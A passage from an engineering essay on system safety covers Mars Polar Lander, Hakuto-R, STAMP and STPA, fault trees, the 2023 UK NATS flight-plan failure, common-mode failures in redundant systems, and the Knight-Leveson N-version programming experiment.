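NASA probably lost a spacecraft in 1999 through the opposite mistake. Mars Polar Lander was the sister craft of Mars Climate Orbiter and reached Mars ten weeks later, on 3 December. It sent no data during its descent, by design, and nobody heard from it again. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) reconstructs the most likely sequence from tests on the ground:

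1. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, with the lander still on its parachute, the movement could set off a sensor for a moment.
2. The software accepted a touchdown signal if it lasted for two consecutive readings. Most of the false signals in the tests lasted long enough, so at least one leg almost certainly produced one. The software stored the result.
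3. At an altitude of 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored one and shut down the engines.
4. The lander was moving at about 13 metres per second. It sped up as it fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the intended speed.

The designers had intended the software to ignore any touchdown signal received before the check became active at 40 metres. The software did not act on the early signal, but kept it stored. Erasing the stored value at 40 metres would have solved the problem.

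The software also checked for broken sensors. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, a sensor that was stuck on would lose its healthy status and could not trigger the shutdown. This check would not have caught the earlier false signal, because the sensor had presumably returned to normal long before the lander reached 40 metres.

NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans required checking that the software could handle brief false signals, although engineers knew the sensors produced them. After correcting some wiring, they did not repeat the full test of the legs unfolding. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), stressed that no flight data confirm this explanation. The board considered six other causes plausible, including a landing site too rough to survive, but thought the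 evidence for the early shutdown compelling.

### Where to set the limit

Hakuto-R's software rejected a true signal, which is the opposite of the error Mars Polar Lander's software made when it accepted a false one. Any check on a sensor can make both errors, and changing its threshold to make one less likely usually makes the other more likely.

The gap that Hakuto-R's software saw between the laser and its estimate could come from three sources: an error in the sensor, an error in the estimate, and a real change in the height of the ground. The check saw only their total. Suppose, with invented figures, that the estimate can be wrong by 300 metres and the ground on a plain varies by 200. A threshold of 500 metres will then never reject a working sensor, and will catch most errors large enough to be dangerous. On a route with a 3-kilometre cliff, the threshold would have to be at least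 3,300 metres to guarantee the same thing, and a rangefinder that was wrong by 2 kilometres could easily pass. No single threshold is good at both jobs on that route. (ispace has not published the real threshold, though it must have been smaller than the gap at the rim.)

A persistence rule has the same trade-off in time. Mars Polar Lander's software could have excluded more of the false signals by waiting for more than two readings before accepting a touchdown. But Leveson notes that the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to AI systems also need such a threshold.

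Engineers can avoid part of the trade-off by giving the check more information. They could add a terrain map to the estimate, so that it includes the jump at the rim. Near a cliff this works only if the lander's estimate of its horizontal position is accurate, because an error of a few hundred metres would make the jump come earlier or later than predicted. A second altimeter of a different type would give the software something besides the inertial estimate to compare with the laser reading.

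Another remedy had been in print for 23 years when Hakuto-R crashed. Mars Polar Lander had a rule much like Hakuto-R's. It compared the first speed measurement from the landing radar with an inertial estimate and rejected the measurement if the two were too far apart. The JPL Special Review Board pointed out that if the inertial estimate was badly wrong, the software would reject every radar measurement and have no way to recover. The project had loosened the threshold in the month before landing to make this less likely. The board recommended that the software collect several radar measurements that agree with one another before comparing them with the estimate, and that it take corrective action if the rejections continue.

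Either change might have saved Hakuto-R, because the laser presumably kept giving consistent readings after the lander passed the crater rim. They would not catch every fault, since a rangefinder with a constant 3-kilometre error would also give consistent readings. But the software could at least have treated a long series of plausible measurements as evidence against its own altitude estimate.

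How a system responds after rejecting a reading matters at least as much as the threshold for rejecting it. The redesigned MCAS can switch off when its two sensors disagree, because an airliner flies well enough without it. But a lander close to the Moon still has to land if it stops using its rangefinder, and it has to rely on a height estimate that it can no longer correct. Rejecting bad readings for a few seconds is probably safe, but rejecting the whole instrument for the rest of the descent makes a crash very likely unless the lander has another way to measure its height.

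But the designers were right to worry about the sensor. In June 2025 ispace's second lander also crashed, and this time the rangefinder was at fault. It produced valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and thought it likely that the rangefinder had deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected from the start. The supplier had discontinued the model used on the first mission, so the second lander carried a different one, jatan.space reports. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that company officials said the software fixes made after the first crash had worked. Removing all protection against a faulty rangefinder would therefore have been a poor response to the first crash.

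### Safety as a control problem

*A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* presents Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which fits these landings better than a search for broken parts. Traditional models describe an accident as a chain of events, each of which had to happen before the next. Leveson objects that investigators decide rather arbitrarily where to stop following the chain backwards. They often stop at an event that looks familiar, has a known remedy or is politically convenient to blame.

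Her example is an American helicopter that friendly forces shot down over Iraq in 1994. The official chain of events included the pilots' failure to change to the required radio frequency, which made them look partly responsible. Another account showed that their commander had made an exception to the rule to reduce a different danger, so the pilots were following orders.

STAMP starts with safety constraints, conditions that the system must always maintain. A lander's software, for example, must control the speed of descent. An accident happens when the system does not enforce a constraint, whether because a part broke, because the software's model of the situation was wrong, or because managers did not make sure that somebody checked it. STAMP therefore covers component failures too. Leveson describes the Space Shuttle Challenger's O-rings as failing to control the release of hot gas.

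Safety is a property of the whole system in this model. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens and closes without knowing where it will be installed, but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to. Leveson draws the same conclusion about software modules, and criticizes standards that assign a safety level to a module in isolation from its use. Hakuto-R's rejection rule was unsafe on a flight to Atlas, though the same code might have been safe on a flight to Lacus Somniorum.

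STAMP also applies to organizations. Leveson's main illustration is the loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999, after an engineer entered a wrong constant in a software filter. The filter reduced the measured roll rate to zero, the rocket lost control of its orientation, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit. The satellite's manufacturer had determined that the filtering was unnecessary, but the filter stayed in the software for consistency. On the day of the launch, the software was already failing to register the Earth's rotation, but nobody was responsible for checking that figure. Analysts who treat the accident as a chain of events would name the typing error as the cause, while those using STAMP would examine the process for setting such constants, which investigators found no single person owned.

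### Working through the descent with STPA

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in advance, whereas an accident model explains accidents afterwards. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe and then look for how that could happen.

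A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is not given when needed, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or continued too long. The table applies these to two commands in Hakuto-R's descent, and asterisks mark what happened in 2023.

| How the command is unsafe | Descend slowly under power for touchdown | Stop using the rangefinder |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The lander reaches the ground at high speed | The software continues to use false altitudes from a broken sensor |
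| Given when it should not be | The lander slows for touchdown above ground where it cannot land | The software excludes a working sensor* |
| Given at the wrong time | The lander slows down while it is still kilometres up* | The software excludes a broken sensor only after it has spoiled the estimate |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The engine stops above the ground, or the slow descent continues until the fuel runs out* | The software never goes back to a sensor whose readings have become plausible again* |

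Engineers can turn each entry into a safety constraint. For example, the last entry in the right-hand column could become a rule that the software must reconsider the rangefinder after a set number of consistent readings, which is close to what the JPL board recommended.

The analysts would next ask why the software might exclude a working sensor. The software's estimate could be wrong, or the estimate and the reading could differ for a legitimate reason. The second possibility would give the analysts good reason to look at the terrain. If ispace had kept such a table, the change of landing site would have been an obvious occasion to review it.

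The method is much easier to apply correctly after a crash. Someone using it in 2021, when the planned landing site was the flat plain of Lacus Somniorum, might have identified the same unsafe command and decided that no real terrain could cause it. That would have been correct for that site. The analysis would have helped only if the team had recorded the reason and checked it when the site changed.

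### A fault tree that lists only broken parts

Fault trees, which AECL used for the Therac-25, start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. For a lander that hits the Moon too fast, a tree limited to broken parts would include an engine that does not fire, a leaking tank, a computer that stops and a rangefinder that reports a false altitude. The rejection rule would appear there only as a protection.

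Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rangefinder reports a false altitude on 1 landing in 100, and the rule misses 1 in 20 of these cases. The tree then gives a risk of 1 in 2,000 from false altitudes, so the rule seems to reduce that risk by a factor of 20. But suppose that on 1 landing in 50 the lander also crosses a cliff tall enough to trigger the rule, and crashes each time. The total risk is then slightly more than 1 in 50, about twice what it would be without the rule. A calculation can count the benefit of a safety check and leave out the harm, because no part has to break for the harm to occur.

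Analysts can add a branch to a fault tree for a working sensor that the software rejects. Leveson argues that fault trees are not very effective against design errors, but Mars Polar Lander complicates her argument. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts, who drew up a fault tree for Polar Lander's landing. According to the JPL Special Review Board, the tree included the probable cause of the lander's loss, an early signal from the touchdown sensors. When the experts asked about the signal, the contractor described the software's behavior incorrectly. That description and the contractor's account of the testing left them with no concerns.

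Fault-tree analysis did find the hazard, but only when the lander was already on its way to Mars, because the project had not formally carried out such an analysis of the whole system before launch. The engineers could still have changed some software settings, as they did with the radar threshold. The project lacked a test that compared the description with the real code. STPA would have needed the same test, because an analyst who believes a wrong description will reach the wrong answer with any method.

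### Experiments comparing the methods

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published a controlled experiment on this question in 2015. They asked 21 bachelor's and master's students to analyse three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students used STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst takes each part and works out what would happen if it failed. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA. There was no statistically significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand and use, but STPA took inexperienced analysts longer.

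A later case study was less favourable to STPA. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared it with FMEA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and concluded that the two methods delivered similar results. The comparison was qualitative and covered only one system, so it can't show that the methods are equally good in general.

The experiment is better evidence of the method's effect, but its subjects were students, and professional analysts might do better with a fault tree than beginners do. Counting requirements also gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one that would have saved a spacecraft. Together, the two studies make it plausible that STPA prompts people to think of more software problems and takes some extra time, but they do not establish that it prevents more accidents.

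### Is this just another name for a design fault?

A critic could object that the phrase "no component failed" is misleading, because Hakuto-R's software was a component and a design fault caused it to make the wrong decision. The company itself attributed the crash to the software. Under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because its specification was inadequate, so the software's service can easily be described as having failed. On this view, Leveson is using a grander term for an ordinary software bug.

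The objection to the wording is correct, because the crash involved a design fault even if we call it a system accident. The objection is stronger for Mars Polar Lander. Leveson counts that loss among those in which the software operated as specified, because the software requirements did not describe the false signals. But she also reports that the software was required to protect against a premature touchdown signal, and the board says this protection was not properly implemented. The software kept a stored value that should have been erased, which most programmers would call a bug.

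Whether a component failed or worked as designed affects what engineers do next. If a rangefinder breaks, they can buy a better one or install two. Neither would have helped Hakuto-R, since a second working laser would have measured the same jump, and the software would presumably have rejected that reading too. Testing the rejection rule by itself would not have helped either, because the rule would have rejected a sudden jump of 3 kilometres, as designed, and passed the test.

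The fault also has no fixed location in the code. With the old landing site, the rule might always have worked well, and no reviewer could have found the problem without knowing where the lander was going. This argument is convincing for Hakuto-R but less so for Mars Polar Lander, where someone who read the code closely and knew about the false signals could have found the error. "No component failed" is a useful description when investigators respond by examining the conditions around a component, but it becomes an excuse if they use it to avoid examining the component itself.

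### Working parts and dangerous cars

In the car industry, ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems work as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving itself. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when those systems malfunction.

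When a car with radar-based automatic braking approaches a dip in the road under a steel bridge, the radar may correctly detect the bridge, but the software may treat it as a stationary vehicle. The car then brakes hard in front of the traffic behind it, although no component has failed. Under the standard, the software's inability to tell a bridge from a vehicle would be a *functional insufficiency*, and the dip with the bridge above it would be a *triggering condition*. Hakuto-R's rule likewise had a functional insufficiency, and the crater rim was the triggering condition.

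The manufacturer has to look for such combinations and evaluate the risk. It can then improve the function, for example with a camera that recognizes bridges, or restrict where and when the function operates. Restricting the function is often cheaper, and ispace could have done this by going back to Lacus Somniorum as its landing site. The manufacturer could also make the braking less sensitive, but the car might then ignore a real stationary vehicle. The lander's designers faced the same trade-off.

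The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers test the known hazardous situations directly. For the unknown ones they need other evidence, such as long drives on varied roads or large numbers of simulated situations, and they keep collecting reports after the car is on sale. The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

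Nobody can measure the size of the unknown group directly, so the manufacturer has to argue from how rarely new hazards turn up. That argument depends on where the cars have been driving. A test fleet that stays in a flat region may report no trouble with dips and bridges for years, but that record would be weak evidence of how the cars would handle a mountain road.

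## The UK flight-planning failure of 2023: a backup running the same software

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, one unusual flight plan stopped both the UK air traffic control system that processes flight plans and its backup. The backup was a complete system in a separate room, with its own power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software. Similarly, a second rangefinder would not have saved Hakuto-R, because the software would presumably have rejected the readings from both.

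The system belongs to NATS, the company that controls most flights over the UK. The main accounts of the failure are NATS's own investigation and the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a four-member panel wrote for the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

### A flight from Los Angeles to Paris

An airline describes a planned route using waypoints, which are named points on the map, and airways, which are fixed routes between them. A plan that names an airway need not list every waypoint along it. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic in Europe, fills in the missing waypoints and sends NATS both the airline's route and its own longer list. A NATS system called FPRSA-R then extracts the UK part of the route and converts it into a format that an older flight-data system can use.

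At 08:32, FPRSA-R received the plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris, which would cross the UK on the way. The plan complied with the international rules. NATS reconstructed what the software did with it:

1. In the longer list, the software correctly identified APSOV as the waypoint where the flight would enter UK airspace and SITET as the one where it would leave.
2. It looked for both in the airline's route. It found APSOV but not SITET, because the airline had named only an airway for that stretch.
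3. The designers had allowed for this. The software tried the next waypoint in the longer list, ETRAT, but the airline's route did not include that either.
4. Next came DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The software found DVL in the airline's route, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away. The aircraft would pass it long before reaching the UK.
5. The flight now appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The software could not extract a route between those two points, so it raised a critical exception, its last resort when it cannot safely continue.

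The next waypoint after Deauville in the longer list was LGL, which was also in the airline's route, in the right place. If the flight had crossed the United States without passing Devil's Lake, the software would presumably have tried LGL next and processed the plan normally.

The same service had flown before on slightly different tracks without causing trouble. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share their code with another, a problem the industry knows about, but the failure required a rare combination of conditions. The two duplicates had to lie outside the UK, one before it and one after it, with the second close to the exit point. The airline's route also had to include the first duplicate but omit both the second and the exit point.

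### Why restarting did not help

The primary system disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode so that it could not send corrupt data to air traffic controllers. The backup took over immediately, as designed. It then received the same plan, followed the same steps and shut itself down too, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

The backup received the plan because AMS-UK, the message switch that passed incoming plans to FPRSA-R, removed each plan from its queue only when FPRSA-R acknowledged it. FPRSA-R had shut down before it could acknowledge this plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R stopped again. The switch had no function for removing a message after repeated failures.

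Restarting FPRSA-R cleared its memory but did not remove the flight plan that had stopped it, which was stored in the switch. Engineers first tried restarting the software at 08:59, without success. The engineer qualified to restart the hardware was on call at home and reached the control centre at 11:47 after driving through heavy traffic. Several attempts to restart the hardware also failed.

A sensible precaution made the diagnosis harder. Staff had created a "pause queue" in the switch to hold back flight plans during the repair, but it held only newly arriving plans. The plan that caused the failure was already in a different queue, which sent its contents automatically. Because staff believed the switch was sending nothing, they wrongly ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and looked for more complicated faults inside FPRSA-R.

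At 12:39 NATS contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which had made both systems. The supplier's engineers saw in the logs that one message was arriving repeatedly. Nineteen minutes after the call began, they told the operator to move the waiting messages into a separate queue. They did not yet know what was wrong with the flight plan in the repeated message, but isolating it let the others through. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped. NATS concluded that calling the supplier earlier would most likely have shortened the failure.

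### A loss of service

FPRSA-R typically processed about 800 flight plans an hour in busy periods, while staff typing them in by hand could enter about 60. The flight-data system already held plans for the next four hours, but these became less accurate as flights changed their times and routes. NATS therefore had to reduce traffic before the four hours were over. From 11:00 it allowed 360 flights an hour across the UK, and by 13:00 only 30 an hour, although staff exempted hundreds of flights from the limits.

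Airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). The disruption affected over 700,000 passengers and others. Many were affected for several days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. The review panel estimated that airlines lost about £65 million and that the total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million.

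Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. NATS kept the loss of service from becoming dangerous by holding aircraft on the ground, which was not possible for Ariane 5 when its computers shut themselves down in flight.

### What was missing from the code

The specification had covered duplicate waypoints. NATS had given the supplier a guide to extracting the UK part of a route. If the programmers had followed it fully, the software would have ignored any duplicate before the entry point, including Devil's Lake. But NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement. The supplier told the panel that the code proved more complex than expected and that this logic was missed.

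The panel expected that tests by the supplier, and then by NATS, would have checked for logic that the design document described. Both companies said that nobody could reasonably have identified the flight's unique circumstances before the system went into service. The panel's view is more convincing, because the testers could have taken the rule from the guide and invented a flight plan to test it without predicting a flight over North Dakota and Deauville.

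In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the French Bee plan through the original 2018 version of the software, and it did not stop. That version also lacked the rule about duplicates, but it had a separate check that treated an exit before an entry as invalid. The software sent the plan to staff for manual handling and continued with the next one.

NATS had not known that this check existed. In 2021 the supplier rewrote much of the code to prepare for a new way of routing aircraft through the upper airspace controlled from Prestwick in Scotland, and the check was not in the new version. The acceptance tests used more than 400,000 flight plans, some with other kinds of duplicate waypoint, but none had the fatal combination. (The 15 million plans that NATS cites as the system's record since 2018 therefore include several years of plans processed by versions that had the check.)

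The lost check resembles the G-force condition that Boeing removed from MCAS. In both cases, a change removed a safeguard that the people responsible for the system had not listed as one. Otherwise the failure has little to do with software reuse, since the program was doing its original job in its original place. The case matters mainly because the backup ran the same software as the primary and so could not protect against a fault in it.

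### The arithmetic of a second copy

Suppose a computer has a probability p of failing in any given month. If two such computers fail independently, the probability of both failing in the same month is p². If p is 1 in 1,000, then p² is 1 in a million, so the second computer appears to make the system a thousand times safer.

This calculation does not work for a deterministic software fault, which occurs every time the software processes a triggering input. For such a fault, p is the probability that a triggering input arrives during the month. If both computers process that input, both fail. The probability of losing both is therefore p, or 1 in 1,000, and adding more copies would not reduce it.

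Real systems have independent failures as well as shared ones. Reliability engineers often describe the mixture with a *beta factor*, written β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. The probability that both fail is then approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, such as a flood that reaches both computers, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5 percent, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009, for a total of roughly 1 in 20,000. The second computer makes the system about 20 times safer instead of a thousand times, and almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

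Now suppose those figures describe only the hardware, and the software also has a fault that some input will trigger in 1 month out of 10,000. β is 1 for this fault, so it adds 0.0001 to the risk of losing both computers, raising it to about 1 in 6,600. The software causes only one in 11 of each computer's failures but two-thirds of the failures of both at once. An engineer who applied the hardware's 5 percent to all failures would underestimate the risk of losing both computers by a factor of almost three.

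These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain for software. Nobody at NATS could have estimated the probability of the French Bee plan without knowing that the rule was missing, and anyone who knew that would have added the rule. The formula still helps in deciding where to spend money. If shared causes already account for most double failures, a more reliable power supply or a third identical computer will do very little to prevent them.

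### Four generators that could stop together

The beta factor for a software fault can also depend on how people operate the system. In 2015 the FAA issued an order about the Boeing 787, which has two generators on each engine and a control unit for each generator. After 248 days of continuous power, a counter in the unit's software overflowed, and the unit went into a fail-safe mode that stopped its generator from supplying power. If all four units had been started at the same time, they would all shut off their generators at once, and the aircraft could lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

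The number of days suggests that the counter was a signed 32-bit integer that advanced every hundredth of a second. This common format for whole numbers overflows at 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648. At that rate, the counter would overflow after 21,474,836 seconds, or about 248.6 days.

Boeing found the problem in a laboratory test. Until new software was available, the FAA required airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least once every 120 days, which reset the counters. As with the two Patriot batteries, restarting each unit on a different day would also have helped. The four units would then have failed at different times, leaving time to react to the first failure, instead of failing together and cutting off all main power.

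Restarting the two computers at different times would not have prevented the failure, because the contents of the French Bee flight plan triggered the FPRSA-R fault regardless of how long either computer had been running.

### What identical copies protect against

A backup running the same software is still worthwhile because hardware can fail. NATS and its supplier told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures in the primary system and failures in its connections to other systems. Keeping the two systems in separate rooms also helps protect against a local fire or flood, and giving them separate power supplies helps protect against an electrical fault.

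Identical copies can also protect against some software faults. For example, some race conditions cause an error only when tasks happen to run with a particular timing, which a second computer is unlikely to repeat. A restart often clears such errors for the same reason. The protection is weaker if the two computers run in exact step, or if the backup copies the primary's memory when it takes over, because it may copy the damaged data too.

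| Cause of the failure | Does an identical backup help? | Does a restart help? |
|---|---|---|
| A broken part or power supply | Yes, if the backup does not share it | Seldom |
| A rare coincidence in timing between tasks | Usually, unless both copies run in exact step | Usually |
| A counter that overflows after a long run | Only if the copies started at different times | Yes, until the counter fills again |
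| A particular input | No, if the backup receives it too | No, if the input is still waiting |

Designers can use a list like this before adding a backup to check which failures they expect it to cover. For FPRSA-R, a backup that covered the failures in the first two rows was probably a reasonable choice. The mistake was to send the backup an input that had just stopped an identical program.

### The case for a different program

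NATS had lost a system in a similar way before. On 12 December 2014, a server failed because of a fault in software from the 1990s. According to The Conversation's *Air traffic control failure shows we need a better approach to programming*, the software should have allowed 193 active workstations, but someone had set the limit to 151, and the server failed when the number reached 153. The second channel failed in the same way.

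After the 2023 failure, many of the organizations that gave evidence to the panel asked why the backup still ran the same software. The panel described this as a lack of software diversity that could lead to a common-mode failure. It recommended that NATS review its policy and explain, with evidence, which of its systems have diverse software and which do not, but it did not tell NATS to install a different program.

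NATS answered that the main obstacle was the cost of developing a second program, integrating it and proving it safe. The company uses diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft, but neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that used it for flight plans. The costs would also continue after installation, because each change to the airspace could require changes to both programs. In 2021, for example, programmers might have had to rewrite both.

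The panel did not publish an estimate for a second program, so the argument is hard to check, but a rough calculation shows why NATS and its customers might disagree about it. If a failure costing £75 million to £100 million happened once in 20 years, preventing it would be worth about £4 million to £5 million a year to everyone affected. NATS expected a penalty of only about £1.8 million for missing its 2023 targets, or £90,000 a year over 20 years. A second program could therefore benefit UK aviation as a whole even if NATS, which would have to pay for it, lost money on it. The panel recommended that the regulator consider strengthening NATS's financial incentives to provide a resilient service.

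It is also uncertain how much protection a second program would give, since separately written programs may fail on the same inputs. The 2018 and 2021 versions of FPRSA-R, for example, both lacked the rule about duplicates, but the 2018 version had a check that stopped this mistake from doing much harm. A backup using the 2018 version would have kept working after receiving the French Bee plan. NATS could not simply have retained that version, however, because the software had to change when the airspace did.

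### Keeping the bad message away from the backup

A cheaper solution would have been to keep the backup's software unchanged and control which data reached it. Programmers use the term *poison message* for a message that repeatedly causes the program reading it to stop. A common remedy is to move the message to a separate queue after one or more failed attempts, alert a person and continue with the next message. When the panel asked, the supplier agreed that, with hindsight, the designers should have kept data that had already stopped the primary from reaching the backup.

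The two companies gave several reasons for the original design:

- Messages about a flight have to arrive in the right order, because later ones change earlier ones. If the first is missing, an update may be corrupted.
- The software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many, so continuing might have been unsafe.
- The error prevented the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue and sent it for manual handling.

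The danger raised in the first objection is real, but setting a message aside does not delete it. The switch could also hold back later messages about the same flight until someone had dealt with the first. Staff had enough time to do this, because they could enter about 60 plans an hour and the French Bee flight was not due to enter UK airspace until 12:32, four hours later.

The second objection is stronger, because a program that skips every plan it cannot process might discard hundreds before anyone notices. Limiting the backup to one skip would remove most of that risk. It could skip the plan that had stopped the primary and raise an alarm, then shut down if another plan caused the same error. At worst, the system would have shut down slightly later than it did.

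The third objection is based on how the 2021 version worked. The engineer's discovery in June 2024 largely answers it, because the 2018 version had sent this same plan for manual handling while continuing to process others. NATS had given the panel its reasons before anyone knew this. The panel had already concluded that the design should have included something like quarantine, and in July 2024 it added that the new evidence strengthened this conclusion.

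Few safety-related systems could use quarantine more easily than flight planning, because flight plans arrive hours before anyone needs them and each concerns a single aircraft. An aircraft's flight-control computer, by contrast, cannot put a sensor reading aside for a person to examine later. Quarantine is also of little use if the message is harmless and the fault lies in the program's memory, because the next message would cause the same failure.

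### Changes since 2023

NATS first added filters to the message switch to catch plans with the same features. On 19 September 2023, three weeks after the failure, it installed a correction that stops the software from searching for an exit point before the entry point. This removes the fault that the French Bee plan exposed, but it does not address other inputs that might stop both computers. In 2024 the regulator said it would work with NATS to ensure FPRSA-R could keep running when it encountered errors that nobody had specified in advance.

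NATS did not include software diversity among the actions it took after its own investigation. It wrote a separate policy document and review to answer the panel, and submitted its evidence in April 2025. The Civil Aviation Authority judged the recommendations on diversity and software testing complete in December 2025. In June 2026, its *Addendum* (2026) listed all 34 of the panel's recommendations as complete or part of continuing practice. In its updates, the regulator does not describe the diversity policy or say whether the flight-plan backup now runs different software. The panel had asked only for a review and an explanation on diversity, so NATS could have met that recommendation without changing the backup. NATS plans to replace both FPRSA-R and the older flight-data system in 2030.

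Another NATS failure, a radar-related problem on 30 July 2025, disrupted hundreds of flights. A spokesperson said that NATS had resolved it by quickly switching to the backup system (Topham, 2025, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*). NATS uses diverse software for radar, but the recovery does not necessarily show that diversity helped, because an identical backup would have worked just as well if the fault was in the hardware.

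## The Knight-Leveson experiment and its 2026 repetition: do different programs fail independently?

A backup running different software would have helped NATS only if the second program could process the flight plan that stopped the first. Because copying a program also copies its dormant faults, Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed *N-version programming* in the late 1970s. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter compares the outputs and selects the majority output.

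If each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million. Some supporters concluded that the individual programs would need less testing, and one suggestion was to order them by post from hobbyist programmers. These hopes depended on the assumption that people who work independently write programs that fail independently, which nobody had properly tested.

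### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (Leveson later investigated the Therac-25 and developed STAMP.) They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal.

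The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It received up to 100 points from a radar, checked 15 conditions, and combined the results into a decision. Most of the conditions were geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. An earlier experiment had used the same task, which had helped remove many ambiguities from the specification.

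The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct answers. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have led the students to fix the same faults in every program.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 true-or-false values per input, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occur every ten minutes, a million inputs correspond to about 20 years of operation.

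Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some coincidences would happen even if the failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson worked out how many to expect from each program's own failure rate. They expressed the excess as a number of standard deviations:

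z = (K − μ) / √(μ(1 − μ/n))

Here K is the observed number of coincident failures, μ is the number expected if the programs fail independently, and n is the number of tests. They report a z of 100.51, and 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. They do not print μ, but solving the equation with K = 1,255 and n = 1,000,000 gives about 126. The programs therefore failed together about ten times as often as expected under independence.

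Individual pairs could be much worse. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Program 20, from California, failed 936 times, including every time program 8 failed. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

### Mistakes that programmers share

One shared mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, between the lines to the other two. The angle is zero if that point is at the end of the row and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student checked for zero but forgot about 180.

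This mistake caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed. Whenever the second program failed from this cause, the first did too. Two such programs in a group of three would outvote a correct one.

Four students made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with perfect arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so a computer with limited precision can treat two slightly different angles as equal. Although the four programs shared this fault and it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each, it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

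About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder, so different people went wrong in the same places. Another possibility is that compilers and tests tend to catch one person's careless slips but miss misunderstandings that several people share. Both explanations are plausible. If the second is right, more testing may not make the remaining failures more independent.

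### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that coincident failures are likely if some inputs are harder than others. This holds even if the programmers don't copy each other or make the same mistake.

Imagine everyone who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these people whose program would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Now choose two of them at random:

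1. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The programmers worked separately, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)².
2. The overall chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use.
3. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance.

The result is:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

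The first term is the probability that both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Because the variance cannot be negative, two programs chosen in this way fail together, on average, at least that often. They fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and a program has a 0.1 probability of failing on each of the other 1 percent. The average difficulty is 0.01 × 0.1, so a single program fails on 1 input in 1,000.

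| Assumption about the two programs | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.001², or 1 in 1,000,000 |
| They share the same hard inputs | 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000 |
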